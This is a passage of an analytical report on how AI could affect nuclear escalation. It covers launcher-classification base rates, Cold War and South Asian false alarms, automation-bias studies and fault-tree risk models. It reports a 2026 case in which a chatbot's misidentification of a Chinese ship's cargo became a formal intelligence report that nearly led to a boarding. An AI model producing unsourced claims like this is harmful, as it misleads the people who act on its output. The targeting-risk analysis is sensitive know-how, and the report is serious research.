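Of the 74 launchers labelled conventional, two, or 2.7 per cent, are nuclear. The "nuclear" label is much less reliable, since only 18 of the 26 launchers given it, or 69 per cent, are nuclear. A leader who knew only that the classifier was "90 per cent accurate" would trust the "nuclear" label too much and the "conventional" label too little.

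If the attacker strikes 40 launchers labelled conventional, and the errors are independent, it has about a 67 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher (1 − 0.973⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). Without a classifier, it would run the same risk by striking five launchers at random (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The classifier makes each strike about seven times less likely to hit a nuclear launcher, but the total risk does not fall if the attacker responds by striking eight times as many launchers. If it used the classifier and still struck only five, the risk would fall to 13 per cent.

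The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these illustrative cases show.

| Case | Nuclear share | Right on nuclear | Right on conventional | Chance that a "conventional" launcher is nuclear | Chance of hitting at least one in 40 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 90% | 90% | 2.7% | 67% |
| Larger nuclear share, as estimated for the DF-26 | 33% | 90% | 90% | 5.3% | 88% |
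| Nuclear launchers in disguise | 20% | 50% | 90% | 12.2% | 99% |
| Cautious setting | 20% | 99% | 50% | 0.5% | 18% |

The attacker may not notice that its assumptions no longer hold. If a state deploys its nuclear launchers late in a crisis, the share of deployed launchers that are nuclear rises. Any launcher labeled "conventional" is then more likely to be nuclear, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

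Errors may also come in groups. Suppose the 40 launchers belong to four units of ten, and the classifier gives each unit a single label with the same 2.7 per cent chance of error. The chance of hitting any nuclear launcher then falls to about 10 per cent, but a single mistake would lead to the loss of ten. The average number lost is still about one. The owner might dismiss the loss of one nuclear launcher as bad luck, but the loss of ten would look like a disarming attack.

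### Whether better discrimination makes strikes safer

Most writing about AI and nuclear weapons concentrates on the dangers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that these concerns have some basis, but argues that they cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss. Telling nuclear and conventional launchers apart is one area where AI could plausibly reduce the risk. An attacker that wanted to avoid nuclear forces could use a classifier mainly to rule out targets, as in the cautious case above. Software could also check a planned strike against everything known about nearby nuclear units and alert the commander if the strike might affect them. As a simple safeguard for radar images, Shaya suggests referring a target to an analyst whenever the viewing angle differs too much from the angles in the reference library. This doesn't require a better network, because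 the angle of each image is already known.

Telling launchers apart more reliably could also prevent false alarms. If India could tell that a group of dispersing Pakistani missiles was conventional, it would have less reason to put its own nuclear forces on alert.

At the cautious setting, the classifier labels half of the conventional launchers as nuclear, so the attacker leaves them alone and they continue to fire. The attacker's commanders would be under pressure to relax the setting, particularly if they were losing.

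They might also attack launchers that they would otherwise have left alone. They might rule out such attacks if the chance of hitting a nuclear missile were 20 per cent, but accept a 2.7 per cent chance each time. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues call surveillance "action-enabling" if it gives a state new military options, and consider this perhaps the most obviously destabilising of the risks they examine. There is some evidence that AI-assisted forces strike more targets. South Asian Voices reports that the United States hit 2,000 targets in the first four days of its 2026 war with Iran, as many as it hit in about six months of the campaign against Islamic State. But the two wars differed in many ways, so the comparison does not show that better identification caused the increase.

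Human supervision does not guarantee correct identification. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite human oversight. The forces flying those aircraft had every reason to help the operators identify them, whereas the owner of a nuclear launcher may be trying to mislead the attacker. Reviewers may also have little time. Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each target from the Lavender system, which is too little time to trace a launcher back to its depot.

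The state under attack knows only which launchers it has lost, not how the attacker's software classified them. Hersman and colleagues describe a similar problem with underwater drones monitoring attack submarines at a base that also houses nuclear-armed ones. The state that owns the submarines cannot tell which ones the drones are meant to monitor, and may conclude that its nuclear forces are under threat.

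A good classifier may make an honest mistake harder to believe. Suppose, again for illustration, that Pakistan's leaders see a 10 per cent chance that India has begun hunting their nuclear launchers. India then strikes five launchers, and at least one turns out to be nuclear. Assume that a deliberate hunt would certainly have produced such a loss. If Pakistan's leaders think India has no classifier, five random strikes would hit at least one nuclear launcher 67 per cent of the time, so by Bayes' rule their suspicion rises only to 14 per cent. If they think India has the classifier from the first example, a campaign aimed only at conventional launchers would have caused the loss just 13 per cent of the time, and their suspicion rises to 46 per cent. By publicly claiming that its targeting system is 94 per cent accurate, India could therefore make it harder to convince Pakistan later that such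 a strike was an error.

In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, Bahney and Péczeli are less worried about individual weapons and see threats to shared command and control as the main danger. They think Russia would probably understand that attacks on mainly conventional bases did not necessarily signal an overwhelming strategic attack. Leaders would have more evidence than one destroyed launcher, since they could also see which nuclear sites the attacker had spared. But Russia can wait for that evidence after losing a few weapons because its arsenal is very large. Pakistan is less able to wait, and even China might worry if several DF-26s from the same brigade disappeared at once.

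A defender may also fear that the attacker will use the same labels to pick out nuclear launchers for a disarming strike. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *AI and Nuclear* that a state would be considerably more likely to deploy its nuclear weapons if it thought an opponent knew where all of them were.

AI is most likely to reduce the danger when nuclear launchers look different or belong to separate units, when the attacker plans few strikes, and when its commanders have time to check doubtful cases and are willing to leave some conventional launchers alone. False confidence is more likely to outweigh this benefit in a fast campaign against dispersed launchers that can carry either warhead, especially if their owner is trying to deceive the attacker. There is little direct evidence for either effect. Shaya tested civilian vehicles, and Stein and colleagues tested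 armoured vehicles seen mostly from the ground, so neither measured how well software separates nuclear launchers from conventional ones. The historical cases show that people have made identification errors, but not how often a modern system would make them.

Whether launchers can be told apart also depends on the missile. Indian software could plausibly learn to recognise a Nasr by its four-tube launcher and exclude it from a list of conventional targets. But no improvement in imagery would show whether a DF-26 or a Ghaznavi was carrying a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

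## Checking a warning: false alarms and false intelligence

A wrong label on a launcher does no harm until somebody acts on it. Before acting, officers can compare the report with another source, ask whether it makes sense, or wait for more information. A government that sees signs of an incoming attack relies on the same checks but usually has less time for them. For each past error, an analyst needs to know what the system reported, what was really happening, how long people had to check the report, and what exposed the mistake.

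A false alarm occurs when sensors or computers report an attack that isn't happening. False intelligence is a mistaken report about what an opponent has or plans to do, and there are often hours or days to check it. The errors publicly linked to AI so far are cases of false intelligence, but the best evidence on how errors are checked comes from older warning systems.

### How the United States sorted its alarms

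In June 1980, after a run of false alarms, the chairman of the US Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a system with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, processed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, its backup command post and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine much less.

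Officers dealt with suspicious signals in three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference to look at the data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, senior officers joined a threat assessment conference, which began measures to protect the forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
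|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The officers therefore examined about two possible threats a week for 18 months, and none was an attack. Many natural events give off heat that resembles a missile's, and operators kept the satellites sensitive to avoid missing a real launch. Computer faults also caused false alarms. NORAD had kept no record of such faults before June 1980, and its spokesmen estimated that there were two or three a year.

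The number of false alarms depends on which stage is counted. National security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told President Carter that there had been only seven since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had no confidence in any of them.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences were prompted by real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar registered a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning. He wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired missiles in a training exercise, and the projected landing area of one seemed to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of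 Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, when trackers established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) concluded that such alarms could happen again, because no system can cover every exception, but that the other two were preventable.

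### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack, using data from a simulation. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent the data to the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure.

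NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the warning was false, but officers at other command posts could. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained why to Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The main display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and found none, and the satellites detected no launches. The other command posts received some sensor data directly, so their officers noticed the contradiction within 60 seconds. The conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

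In the meantime, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war had taken off without him. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had done so. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure Carter. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that tensions with Moscow were low, which made officers sceptical from the start.

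### The faulty chip of 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them a constant stream of messages. Each had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980, a faulty chip in the device that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that the screen showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles after 12 minutes and, shortly afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed. The Pacific Command's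 airborne command post took off before the conference ended, 32 minutes after the first false display.

Officers at every command post suspected an error within minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screen showed none of the false data because its information came by another route. That helped its officers recognise the error, but it also prevented them from seeing what they were sending to everyone else.

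Engineers then added software to catch the fault if it happened again. It did on 6 June, but the new software failed to identify it at once, and the bomber crews started their engines again. GAO counts the response to this alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, places it below that level.

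Harold Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, assured Carter that the right people had recognised the errors within two to three minutes. An account by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, suggests that the alarm reached the White House before the doubts did. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski, who believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had seen nothing. The National Security Archive dated this episode to November 1979 in 2012, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of night.

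The political scientist Scott Sagan has less confidence in these checks than Brown did. Sagan argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the design of the command system was at fault. He also argues that they might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Reporters at the time asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, and a US official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good.

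### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarms. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, at the centre that monitored the satellites and had to decide whether their warnings were valid. Soviet ground radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and according to armscontrol.ru the Soviet Union had added the satellites that same year to extend this to perhaps 30.

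Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* attributes this mainly to the small number of missiles, since he expected a real American attack to come as a barrage. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars would have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so his first doubts had to rest on judgement. That judgement assumed a massive attack, but a small strike meant to kill the leadership would have looked much like this false alarm.

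Tensions were also far higher than in 1979. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner only weeks earlier, killing 269 people, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Petrov could not order a launch, and the officers above him might have doubted the warning too. No one can therefore know whether he alone prevented a nuclear war, though some popular accounts credit him with it.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a large rocket rising off northern Norway. It was a research rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but the first part of its flight resembled that of an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks in advance. This routine administrative notice should have been the first check against a false alarm, but it had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day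 that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radar track showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has questioned whether the incident was as dangerous as the usual account implies.

### False warnings between India and Pakistan

The night before its first nuclear tests on 28 May 1998, Pakistan told foreign governments that India was about to attack its nuclear sites. It summoned India's ambassador. It also suspected that Israel might take part, because Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. India and Israel denied this, but a country planning an attack would have denied it too, so the denials were weak evidence. The fear ended only when no attack came. Pakistan had hours to check rather than minutes. Because the threat helped to justify the tests, Pakistan also had a motive to publicise it, so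 outsiders cannot be sure how much of the alarm was sincere.

Ten years later, after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, received a phone call from someone who claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. Saima Sial writes in a commentary for CISS that the call nearly brought the two countries to war before officials identified it as a hoax. Officials could check by asking the real Mukherjee, and this still works against a cloned voice as long as somebody contacts the person being impersonated.

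On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile from Sirsa, and it flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing at Mian Channu. The flight lasted less than seven minutes, and Pakistan's air force tracked it. The missile carried no live warhead, but Pakistan could not have known that while it was in the air. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss. India said nothing in public for two days. It then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, and later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

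Pakistan's sensors correctly detected the missile, so comparing their readings would not have shown that the launch was a mistake. The reassuring evidence was that there was no explosion, no second missile and no Indian mobilisation. Relations between the two countries were also fairly calm that month. Sial argues that the result could have been catastrophic if Pakistan's defences had used AI to respond automatically. That is a reasonable warning about automated retaliation, but no evidence suggests that Pakistan plans it.

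### Why most alarms are false, and why the record flatters the checks

Real attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system examines 98 suspicious events a year, the average rate in Hart and Goldwater's figures for possible threats. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, that the system recognises a real attack 99 per cent of the time, and that it mistakes 1 per cent of harmless events for attacks. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

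| Illustrative case | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|
| One sensor with a 1% false-alarm rate | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A better sensor with a 0.1% rate | About 1 in 100 |
| Two independent sensors, each with a 1% rate, that must agree | About 1 in 11 |
| One sensor with a 1% rate, in a month when an attack is 10% likely | More than half |

Adding a second independent sensor helps far more here than making the first one ten times better, although requiring both to agree raises the chance of missing a real attack from 1 to 2 per cent. The last row shows why the same alarm is much more dangerous in a crisis. Officers would then be right to take it more seriously, and a false alarm would be harder to dismiss.

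The known cases are also a selected sample. Most come from the United States, which has declassified many of its records. Even there, an alarm on 28 May 1980, when one screen showed 9,000 missiles for a few seconds, did not become public until 2012. China, India and Pakistan have published nothing comparable. Dramatic stories are more likely to spread, and people may exaggerate them in retelling.

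Every known case ended without nuclear use, because a false alarm that caused a nuclear war would not be on a list of near misses. The good outcomes are therefore weak evidence of how often the checks would fail. If the checks failed one time in five, there would still be a 41 per cent chance of all four American threat assessment conferences ending safely (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The cases are better evidence of how particular checks work.

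### The report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN reported that this was false, relying on four anonymous sources (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were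 in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The military had not commented when the story appeared, and one source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion about what would have followed. China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. Such a mistake can also happen without AI, as it did when the CIA misjudged the Soviet freighter's cargo in 1973.

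AI did make the error harder to spot, because the finished report looked like any other and a reader could not easily see that its central claim came from a chatbot. The chatbot had also merged several sources into one answer, so the reader could no longer check whether they agreed. The officials who stopped the operation had to go back to the original intelligence, and they had time because ships are slow. If the report had been that a mobile launcher was about to leave its garrison, they might have had only minutes.

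CNN's account does not suggest that a fixed procedure caught the mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching them. The number of AI users is also growing. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a memo in which the Pentagon promises to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models.

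### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. American investigators think US forces were probably responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, estimates that the strike killed 120 children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says it killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

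The United States had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating that database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone did an optional further check of the intelligence behind them.

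AI's part in the strike is disputed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside the Maven targeting system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but its report does not show that Claude suggested the school. Newsweek wrote in November that press reports citing US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know whether Claude had played any role. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

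There is good evidence for the database error, which is older than the AI system. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether AI made the error deadlier, because that depends on whether a slower campaign would have vetted the target properly. The same weakness could affect entangled forces. If a database still listed a Pakistani garrison as conventional after a nuclear unit had moved in, software that relied on the entry would pass the error on to every plan that used it.

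### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can test how people respond when a machine is wrong, which historical cases rarely allow. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with fully reliable gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students with the aid still followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

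Professionals are vulnerable too. In a related simulator study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. Two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Similarly, an officer questioned after a false alarm might sincerely report a confirmation that never happened.

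Reading medical images is closer to the work of a surveillance analyst. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so experience greatly reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it.

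In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave a military task to a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either a human analyst or an AI system, and as more or less thoroughly tested. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described.

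The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained officers. The pattern is still worrying for an army that issues chatbots to millions of staff, because many of them will know just enough about chatbots to trust them. None of these experiments involved nuclear warning, where officers train for false alarms and expect them. The Cold War officers were ready to doubt their screens, which is evidence that training and frequent false alarms can counteract automation bias.

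Too many false alarms can also make people ignore a real one, a danger Brown raised with Carter in June 1980. Software that removed most false alarms would reduce that danger, but officers would then get less practice at questioning alarms and would probably find the remaining ones more convincing.

### Which checks AI would strengthen or weaken

The table gives a judgement of how AI might have affected the check that mattered in each case.

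| Case | What exposed the error | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack, 1979 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Helpful if it compares separate feeds, harmful if it merges them before anyone sees them |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Silent sensors, and impossible and conflicting numbers | Helpful, because software can spot such anomalies quickly |
| Petrov, 1983 | One officer's doubt, then the radars' silence | Mixed: better filtering of sunlight, but perhaps less doubt |
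| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The rocket's course | Somewhat helpful, especially in matching launches to advance notices |
| Fear of attack, 1998 | No attack came | Little help, and more convincing fake evidence |
| BrahMos, 2022 | No explosion and no second missile | Harmful if it speeds up the response |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Officials reread the original intelligence | Harmful, because AI hid where the claim came from |
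| Minab school, 2026 | Nothing before the strike | Helpful if it connects databases, harmful if it leaves no time for vetting |

AI is most promising as a way to compare sensors and find faulty ones. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. For cases like Minab, the Los Angeles Times reports a simpler proposal to compare target lists with public maps automatically and refer any discrepancy to a person.

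These tools work best on errors that resemble earlier ones. A program trained on examples of glare might have recognised the sunlight that misled the Soviet satellite, but only if its developers had foreseen such conditions. The software that NORAD added after 3 June 1980 failed three days later against a fault its engineers already knew about.

AI threatens a check most when it makes separate sources depend on one another. In 1979, raw sensor data reached the command posts by a path that bypassed the faulty computer. If a single model had combined satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, one error could have appeared on every screen, seemingly confirmed by both. Commanders can preserve the check by keeping the original feeds visible beside the combined picture, though this gives officers more to look at.

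Leaders may also not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven programme, warned of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), a year before the story of the Chinese ship appeared. He sees language models outside the nuclear command system as an underestimated risk, because their output can end up in assessments that later inform nuclear decisions. He wants any use of generative AI in such assessments to be disclosed. Readers would then know where to look, but someone would still need the time and access to check the original sources.

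Faster analysis could provide time to check a warning. If software delivers an assessment in two minutes instead of 20, a commander can use the 18 minutes saved to check it, or can strike sooner. If the target is a launcher about to drive away, the commander has a strong reason to strike sooner. A government trying to learn whether a missile was fired by mistake has more reason to check, but a missile's flight between India and Pakistan may leave only a few minutes to do so.

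## Modelling how a conventional strike could lead to nuclear use

When a commander acts on a wrong label and destroys a nuclear launcher, the state that lost it still has to interpret the loss and choose a response, and the attacker has to react to that response, before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. Nobody has seen this sequence end in nuclear use, so analysts rely on models of it.

| Kind of model | What it can show | What it cannot show |
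|---|---|---|
| Causal account | How one step could lead to the next, and why | How likely any step is |
| Fault tree or event tree | Which steps matter most, if the inputs are roughly right | Whether the inputs are right, or whether a path is missing |
| Game between language models | How those models behave under given rules | How human leaders would behave |
| Scenario exercise with experts | Reactions that a single analyst would overlook | How often those reactions would occur |

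### Johnson's causal account

Johnson keeps Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation (the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive doctrine) and asks how AI would affect each. Sensors and precise weapons that a state buys for conventional war can look to its rival like tools for hunting nuclear forces. The rival then issues threats or raises its alert level, which the first state takes as unprovoked hostility because it doesn't regard its own purchases as a provocation. Dependence on digital networks adds to the danger, because an army that fights much better with its networks than without them gives its enemy a reason to attack those networks first, and gives itself a reason to strike before that happens.

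Johnson thinks AI could increase uncertainty in war as well as reduce it, because it could give leaders more information than they can check, some of it false. People overloaded with information fall back on mental shortcuts. A third party could exploit this by spreading fake reports that missiles were leaving their garrisons.

Johnson argues that whether a counterforce attack would succeed matters less than whether the other side thinks it would. Chinese analysts, for example, tend to overestimate American military AI, often relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. Johnson also draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A government that believed it was losing its deterrent might therefore take greater risks than one seeking an advantage.

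The strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. Johnson suggests that AI adds rungs that the two sides may place at different heights. One government might rank an intrusion into a dual-use command network with ordinary espionage, while the other ranked it with an attack on its nuclear forces.

This account gives a motive for each step, which much of the older literature did not. But nearly all its claims concern what AI may or could do, and the same article lists effects that would reduce the risk, such as early-warning software that could help China tell conventional weapons from nuclear ones in an incoming attack. The article does not establish whether these effects are larger than those that would increase the risk.

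Johnson's main example has a similar weakness. After a terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir in 2019, false and doctored images spread on social media during an Indian election campaign and inflamed calls for retaliation against Pakistan. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, Johnson writes that the resulting rhetoric led to India's military response. But India had a real attack to respond to, so the episode cannot show how much the disinformation contributed to its response.

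SIPRI argues that military AI outside the nuclear forces could shorten the time for decisions, bias leaders towards action through recommendations they cannot inspect, and threaten second-strike forces through autonomous weapons. At a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm, diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios and discussed whether AI creates new escalation risks or aggravates old ones. Such an exercise can reveal that officials from different countries would read the same event differently, but it can't show how often real governments would do so.

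### A fault tree for war by false alarm

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Engineers use the method to assess nuclear power stations. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their definition of inadvertent war is narrower than the one used for entangled forces, covering only cases in which a state wrongly concludes that it is under nuclear attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

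In the tree, war can begin during a calm period or a crisis. In either case, a false alarm has to pass through the stages of NORAD's conferences, and then leaders have to decide to launch. The alarm may come from usual causes such as faulty computers and natural events, or from a terrorist nuclear explosion that resembles an attack by the other state. During a crisis, an alarm that officers would normally dismiss can also become dangerous if they fail to explain it in time.

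The calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). For each type of alarm, Barrett and colleagues multiply its yearly rate by the chance that every further failure needed for war also occurs. They add the results to get the total yearly rate of war, *r*. The chance of at least one war in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

A similar formula applies to decision time. If officers take *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). Suppose alarms take two minutes to resolve on average. About 0.7 per cent remain unresolved if leaders have ten minutes to decide, and about 13.5 per cent, or 20 times as many, if they have four. A few minutes gained or lost could therefore matter a great deal for neighbours such as India and Pakistan.

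One rule in the tree applies directly to entangled forces. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's finding that, in a nuclear crisis, NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. They also cite a description of Russian doctrine under which Moscow could consider a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of its early-warning or command systems. Under such rules, a conventional strike on a dual-use radar would count as evidence of a nuclear attack, in addition to removing a source of reassurance.

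The main inputs are below.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One crisis in 50 years, or three on a looser count |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | US figures for 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None in four of the seven years, two in each of the others | US figures for 1977–83 |
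| Chance that leaders launch after a serious false alarm | A wide range | No launch in any known case |

The last input is the hardest to estimate, because no leader has ever launched. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the historical record. After *n* cases without a launch, this method gives an average launch probability of 1/(*n* + 2). They knew of only one alarm that had reached a leader as a possible reason to launch, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so their average is one in three. With only one case, that figure comes mostly from the starting assumption.

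Because the inputs are so uncertain, the team ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from each range. The average chance of inadvertent war was about 2 per cent a year and the median 0.9 per cent, with 90 per cent of the results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. In another version, which assumed that leaders never believe an alarm in calm periods, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

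History barely narrows these ranges. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war, from 1975 to 2012, allow them to reject only an annual risk above about 8 per cent. If the true risk were 2 per cent, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of going 37 years without one (0.98³⁷ ≈ 0.47). They note that the engineer Martin Hellman had put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. His agreement with their estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they took their figures for the frequency of crises from him.

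The team put more weight on ranges and trends than on single values. For example, the median fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time. It fell to 0.5 per cent if both lowered their alert level half the time. Terrorism contributed much less than ordinary false alarms. These comparisons are more dependable than the totals because an error in, say, the frequency of crises affects both sides of each comparison.

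Even the trends in a model's results can be products of its method. When Barrett and colleagues halved the rate of false alarms, the estimated risk fell by less than half, because fewer past alarms meant less evidence that officers usually stop them, which raised the estimated failure rate. They also assumed that Russian procedures resembled American ones, that alarm rates had not changed much since 1983 and that most inputs were uncorrelated. An analyst could not simply apply the same tree to India and Pakistan, because neither country publishes data on its false alarms and the tree does not include a conventional strike on a nuclear force.

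### Crisis games between language models

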